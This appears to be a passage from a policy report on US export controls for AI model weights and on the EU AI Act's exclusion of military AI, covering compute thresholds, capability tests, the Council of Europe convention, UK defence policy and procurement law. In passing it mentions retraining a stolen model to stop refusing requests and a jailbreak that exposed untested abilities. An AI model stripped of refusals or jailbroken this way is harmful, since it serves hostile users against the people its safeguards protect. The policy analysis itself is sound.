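The first argument for controlling weights is that their transfer is irreversible. A developer can suspend a customer's account, but it cannot make a foreign intelligence service delete weights it has obtained, and the service could train the model to stop refusing requests. Controls on weights would also protect the chip controls, because a country that acquires a finished model does not need the computers used to train it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's reasons for restricting rented computing include cyber-espionage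 and better conventional weapons, and those concerns apply at least as well to a finished model.

An export control must define which models it covers, and a compute threshold is the easiest definition to apply. A developer knows how many operations it used to train a model, so it can work out whether it needs a licence before running any tests. The EU AI Act uses such a threshold for a different purpose. A compute threshold becomes less reliable over time because engineers keep learning to train equally good models with less computing.

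Epoch AI estimated that between 2012 and 2023 the computing needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months. If that pace continued, matching a model trained with 10^26 operations, the Diffusion Rule's threshold, would take 10^26 × 2^(−t/8) operations after t months. In December 2026, 23 months after the rule was issued, that would be about 1.4 × 10^25, or a seventh of the threshold. A model as capable as the ones the rule was aimed at could then fall well below the threshold.

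By the same arithmetic, a data centre running continuously at the November rule's limit of 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, but only seven months to perform 1.4 × 10^25. Real training runs use perhaps a third of a chip's rated speed, so the seven months would be closer to 21. A Chinese company could in principle stay under the limit and still produce something like the models of early 2025 within two years. This estimate is rough, since the pace of improvement may have changed and text benchmarks don't measure military usefulness.

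Officials can revise a threshold, but a test of what a model can do would stay useful for longer. Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could identify the technical parameters that concern it and place models that meet them in an existing temporary category for items not yet on the list. The president's executive order of 2 June gave officials 60 days to develop classified benchmarks for "covered frontier models". The order sets up a voluntary scheme, but the benchmarks could also support a licence requirement. A capability test costs more, and no one can run it until the developer has finished training. Testers can also miss abilities that users later discover, as the Fable jailbreak showed on a small scale.

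Published weights limit what these controls can achieve. The Diffusion Rule would have exempted closed models weaker than the best open ones. Epoch AI estimated that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, so by that measure a typical closed model would have become exempt about that long after it took the lead. Chinese companies also publish strong models, and American law cannot stop them.

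Four months may still be useful, depending on the danger. For hacking, software owners can use the time to find and repair flaws, which is why Anthropic first gave Mythos to a small group of companies (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models*). For targeting, the time matters much less. An army needs more than four months to connect a model to its sensors, train its staff and change its procedures, so it loses very little by starting with the open model.

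Controls can also drive away suppliers' allied customers. The June letter treated a Canadian lawyer the same as a Russian intelligence officer, and Anthropic's customers had no warning. Spencer Fane now advises companies to require a tested fallback from their AI suppliers and to cover government-ordered shutdowns in their contracts. An allied defence ministry has more at stake than a law firm. It could respond by demanding a copy of the weights on its own network or by adopting a published model. Either would leave Washington with less control than before it intervened.

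A narrower rule would avoid much of this. The bureau could list the unpublished weights of models that pass a capability test, require a licence only for countries under an arms embargo and companies based there, and exempt allies. It would have to publish the criteria. The rule would also need to set security requirements for developers, because licensing does not prevent theft.

Controls on access need a separate decision by Congress. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). The bill would let the bureau regulate remote access to controlled items. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had campaigned for the bill, apparently believing it lacked this power, and then issued the November rule without it. The bill was still a proposal in mid-November, and it expires with this Congress on 3 January 2027. The bureau is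 accepting comments on the November rule until 19 January.

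## The military exclusion in European AI law

The European Union has not put model weights on its export control list, but its AI Act, adopted in 2024, has since August 2025 imposed legal duties on companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe. The Act excludes AI used only for military purposes. A defence ministry can therefore use the same model as a bank under far fewer rules, although the company that supplies both keeps most of its duties.

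### What the Act leaves out

The exclusion is in Article 2(3) of the text published by the Council of the EU (2024). The Act does not apply to areas outside EU law, and it does not affect national governments' powers over national security. Nor does it apply to AI systems that companies or governments market, put into service or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", or to systems that nobody markets in the Union if people there use their output only for those purposes. For example, the Act would not apply if an American company ran such a system in Virginia and sent its reports on satellite images to the Polish army.

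The exclusion depends on the purpose of the activity, not on who carries it out, so a private contractor working for an army is also exempt. ECNL (2022), a European civil society law group, complained that an early draft left unclear whether the exclusion covered missions without lethal force, such as peacekeeping, or systems that companies developed for armies on their own initiative. The final wording covers such systems if the company markets them only for military use. Recital 24, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, links the exclusion to the Union's common defence policy, which includes peacekeeping, but treats humanitarian work as civilian. An army that used its drone software to find earthquake survivors would therefore have to comply with the Act while it did so.

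*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* amended the AI Act in July 2026. It changed other paragraphs of Article 2 but left the military exclusion unchanged. The amendments were meant to simplify compliance, so this omission is only weak evidence that lawmakers reconsidered the exclusion and decided to keep it.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is a treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. It commits states to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

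The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI has separate exclusions for national security and national defence. According to the European Commission (2025), national security activities are excluded on the understanding that states still respect human rights law and democratic institutions. National defence is excluded, with no such understanding, because the Council of Europe's founding statute does not cover it. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the national security exclusion a "blanket exemption". The treaty's members will meet regularly, but a draft EU decision reproduced by EU Monitor would bar the Commission from discussing national security at those meetings, leaving the subject to national governments.

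### One model for a bank and a defence ministry

The AI Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems, which are the products people use, such as a chatbot or a targeting tool with a model inside. The military exclusion in Article 2(3) mentions only systems. Two other exclusions in the same article, for scientific research and for testing before release, mention both systems and models, so the omission looks deliberate. On that reading, a company that sells a frontier model to both a bank and a European defence ministry keeps all its duties for the model after the ministry buys it.

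Those duties include technical documentation for regulators, information for other companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

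A government could reply that the opening sentence of Article 2(3), which protects its national security powers "in any event", applies to the whole Act, including the rules on models. This is a good argument for a model trained solely for one ministry, but a much weaker one for a model that a company already sells to banks, because the company would have the same duties if the ministry had never bought it.

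| | Bank | Defence ministry | Police who borrow the ministry's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's duties for the model | Apply | Apply if the model is also on the civil market | Apply |
| Rules on the product built around the model | Apply | Apply if the company sells the same product to civil customers; a military-only product is exempt | Apply from the first police use |
| Rules on the user | Prohibited practices now; duties for high-risk uses from December 2027 | None under the Act | Prohibited practices now; duties for high-risk uses from December 2027 |

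The ministry currently avoids fewer requirements than the table suggests. Most of the Act's obligations for users apply only to "high-risk" uses such as credit scoring, hiring and policing, and the July amendments postponed them until 2 December 2027, or until August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. For now, the ministry is mainly exempt from the bans on certain practices, some transparency rules and a mild duty to support staff training. From December 2027, the Act will also require the bank to arrange human oversight and keep logs when it scores loan applicants, but it will not require this of the ministry when it ranks targets.

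The word "exclusively" leaves some doubtful cases. If the ministry uses the model to sort applications for a job in its canteen, it is acting much like any other employer, and it is hard to see a defence purpose. Sorting applications for a special forces unit probably does have a defence purpose.

The exclusion also creates a gap when someone adapts a model. *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, explains that under Commission guidance from July 2025, a company that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only in some cases. The main test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into the original. A defence contractor that trained a model further on classified images to recognise air-defence launchers would use far less than that. The contractor would have no duties for the modified model, and its targeting product would be exempt as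 a military system. The original developer's documents would describe only the unmodified version.

Those documents could still help a lawyer or tester who has to approve the weapon. The developer must give them to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems, but it might refuse the contractor because the contractor's system is outside the Act. The contractor could answer that the duty concerns the model rather than the system. A ministry can avoid this dispute by asking for the documents in its contract.

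### When the police borrow a military system

Under recital 24, a military system comes within the Act when someone uses it for policing, even temporarily, and the organisation using it must make sure it complies.

The EU AI Act's restrictions on live facial recognition do not cover an army that uses the software on drone video abroad, but they apply if a city's police borrow the same software to find a suspect in a crowd. National law must allow the police to use it, and only for certain aims, such as stopping a terrorist attack or finding someone suspected of a serious crime. The police must assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system, and get approval from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without approval if they apply within 24 hours, but if the court or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the results.

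From December 2027 the police will also need evidence that the system meets the high-risk requirements. The manufacturer may never have produced that evidence, because it was building for an army, and some records may be classified. Police can avoid the problem by requiring the documentation before they accept the system. *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, from Tech Policy Press, notes that some European companies already sell to both armies and police forces, so such transfers are likely.

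A government could also describe the police operation as national security, which would take it outside the Act again. Verfassungsblog, a site on constitutional law, argues that national and public security are hard to separate, and that the exclusion conflicts with earlier rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. In 2020 the court held that governments cannot escape EU privacy law merely by citing national security when they order phone companies to hand over data. The court could read the AI Act's exclusion as narrowly, but the 2020 ruling concerned orders to private companies, so it is a weaker precedent against a state agency that runs its own software.

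### What the Commission can and cannot reach

The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, require changes or withdrawal, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most capable models also send the Commission safety frameworks, model reports and reports of serious incidents.

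The July amendments gave the Commission's AI Office new powers over products that a developer builds on its own model. The office can enter the developer's premises in the Union, copy records and question staff. If the developer sells the same chatbot to a bank and a defence ministry, the office can investigate the chatbot but not the ministry's use of it, which the law excludes.

If a targeting tool mislabels a school as a barracks and an air strike then kills the people inside, the developer arguably has to report it, because the Act's definition of a serious incident includes a malfunction that indirectly causes a death. But the developer may never find out. Anthropic showed in its American lawsuit that it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, and a European ministry would have no duty under the Act to tell its supplier. The EU treaties also allow a government to withhold information if it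 considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests.

The risk assessment is unlikely to reveal targeting errors either. The Act defines a systemic risk by its significant impact on the EU market, and a mistaken strike in another country does not fit that definition well. The code of practice that developers can use to show compliance concentrates on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and manipulation. Of these, cyberattacks overlap most with what armies want from a frontier model.

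The Commission could therefore affect a military model indirectly. If it required a developer to make its model refuse more requests for help with hacking, a ministry that used the ordinary version would get the stricter model too. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 forbids suppliers to make such changes to models used by American forces without the government's approval. A developer subject to both requirements would probably maintain a separate military version, and the Commission would then learn little from its tests about the version in military use.

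### British policy as a substitute

Where the Act does not apply, each defence ministry writes its own rules. Britain, which left the EU before the Act existed, has one of the more detailed public examples. *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, is the UK Ministry of Defence's main policy on adopting AI. Its cover note says that events in 2023 showed how fast AI was advancing, so the policy was a fairly quick response to the generation of models that began with GPT-4. The latest public version appears to be 1.1, from November 2024.

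JSP 936 applies to the UK Ministry of Defence's AI in general, not just its weapons, so it is broader than the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. It sets out five principles (human centricity, responsibility, understanding, reducing bias and harm, and reliability) and requirements for ethics, safety, security and testing throughout a system's life, according to AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)*. Each major defence organisation has appointed a senior officer to oversee compliance, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*.

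The policy binds the ministry but not Anthropic or Palantir, the ministry's main source of Claude. Officials who want notice of a new version, or the right to test it first, have to get these terms in a contract with Palantir, which may in turn need them from Anthropic.

Outsiders also cannot check much of this. The second part of JSP 936, a toolkit for assessing ethical risks, is not public, according to AI Knowledge Tree's *Supporting Resources*. The officers who oversee compliance work for the organisations they oversee. Urgent purchases are another weak point. In May 2024 the ministry's ethics advisers were discussing how the process for urgent purchases might need to change for AI, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024). Britain must also review new weapons, but a chatbot that summarises intelligence might never get a review.

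### Procurement law and the European Parliament

EU law does regulate how ministries buy defence equipment. Directive 2009/81/EC sets rules for tenders and lets buyers demand commitments on secrecy and security of supply, but it contains no standards for how an AI model must perform. A ministry could use the supply rules to ask an American developer what would happen if the US government cut off foreign access to its models, as it did with two Anthropic models in June.

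The Commission's June 2025 proposal to simplify the directive would exempt contracts for goods and services worth less than €900,000, according to the European Parliament's *Simplifying defence and sensitive security procurement* (2026). That threshold is about double the old one, so a ministry could buy a €600,000 chatbot subscription without an EU-wide tender. The proposal would also let ministries buy innovative products directly from competitive research projects, according to PLMJ's *Defense Readiness Omnibus* (2025), much as the Pentagon moves from a prototype agreement to a larger purchase.

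Negotiators for the Council and the Parliament reached a provisional deal on the Defence Omnibus in June 2026. The Good Lobby's *The EU Defence Omnibus is now law* (2026) was premature, because both institutions still had to adopt the text formally. The Commission had also scheduled a full revision of the directive for the third quarter of 2026. Governments left the "European preference" in defence purchases to that revision, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Council agrees position on simplification package to boost Europe's defence industry*. This could matter more for frontier models than the AI Act, since a strong preference would steer ministries away from the American companies that make most of the leading closed models.

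The European Parliament has gone further than EU law by calling, in resolutions of 2018 and 2021, for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control. But these resolutions do not bind governments, and the Parliament later approved an AI Act that does not cover such weapons. Its committees' December 2025 report on the procurement reform, summarised in the European Parliament's *Committee report tabled for plenary, 1st reading/single reading* (2025), is about removing obstacles and speeding up purchases.

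### Arguments over the exclusion

Supporters of the exclusion cite the EU treaties, which make national security the sole responsibility of each member state. The AI Act rests on the Union's power to regulate its internal market, which is an odd basis for deciding how an army may use force. Critics can answer that the Union already uses market rules to govern defence purchases. That argument supports common rules on documentation or notice of updates, which concern the product, but not rules on when a commander may rely on a model's advice.

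Secrecy is the more practical reason for the exclusion. A civilian inspector without clearance cannot examine a classified targeting system, and an enemy could learn from a public register what an army's software can do. But the Act already handles some secret material. Police notify two outside authorities when they use live face recognition, and leave out sensitive operational data. Secrecy is therefore a poor reason to rule out outside inspection, which inspectors with security clearance could carry out. Statewatch's *Cop out* makes a related complaint, that secrecy keeps the development of AI for policing and border control out of public view and political debate.

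The drafters also argued in recital 24 that public international law is a better framework for the use of lethal force. They are largely right about strikes, because the AI Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and rights, and it would make little sense to apply that standard to the people a weapon targets. But humanitarian law provides much less guidance on testing, record-keeping and software updates, which the Act regulates in detail for civil uses.

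The critics' best argument is that the most dangerous uses of AI face the fewest civil rules. The Act bans police from using AI to predict, solely from profiling, that a person will commit a crime. But an army that used software like Israel's targeting tool Lavender to list people for air strikes would be outside the Act, though the law of war would still bind it. Justinas Lingevičius, a political scientist at Vilnius University, told Tech Policy Press that the exemption leaves military AI "largely outside regulation". That overstates the gap, given humanitarian law, weapons reviews and national policies, but it is closer to the truth for software that recommends targets.

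Member states could close much of this gap without changing the Act. Because the exclusion leaves defence to them, a national parliament can apply the Act's requirements on logging, testing and human oversight to its own defence ministry and have security-cleared inspectors enforce them. Software that adds names or addresses to a target list would be a sensible place to start.
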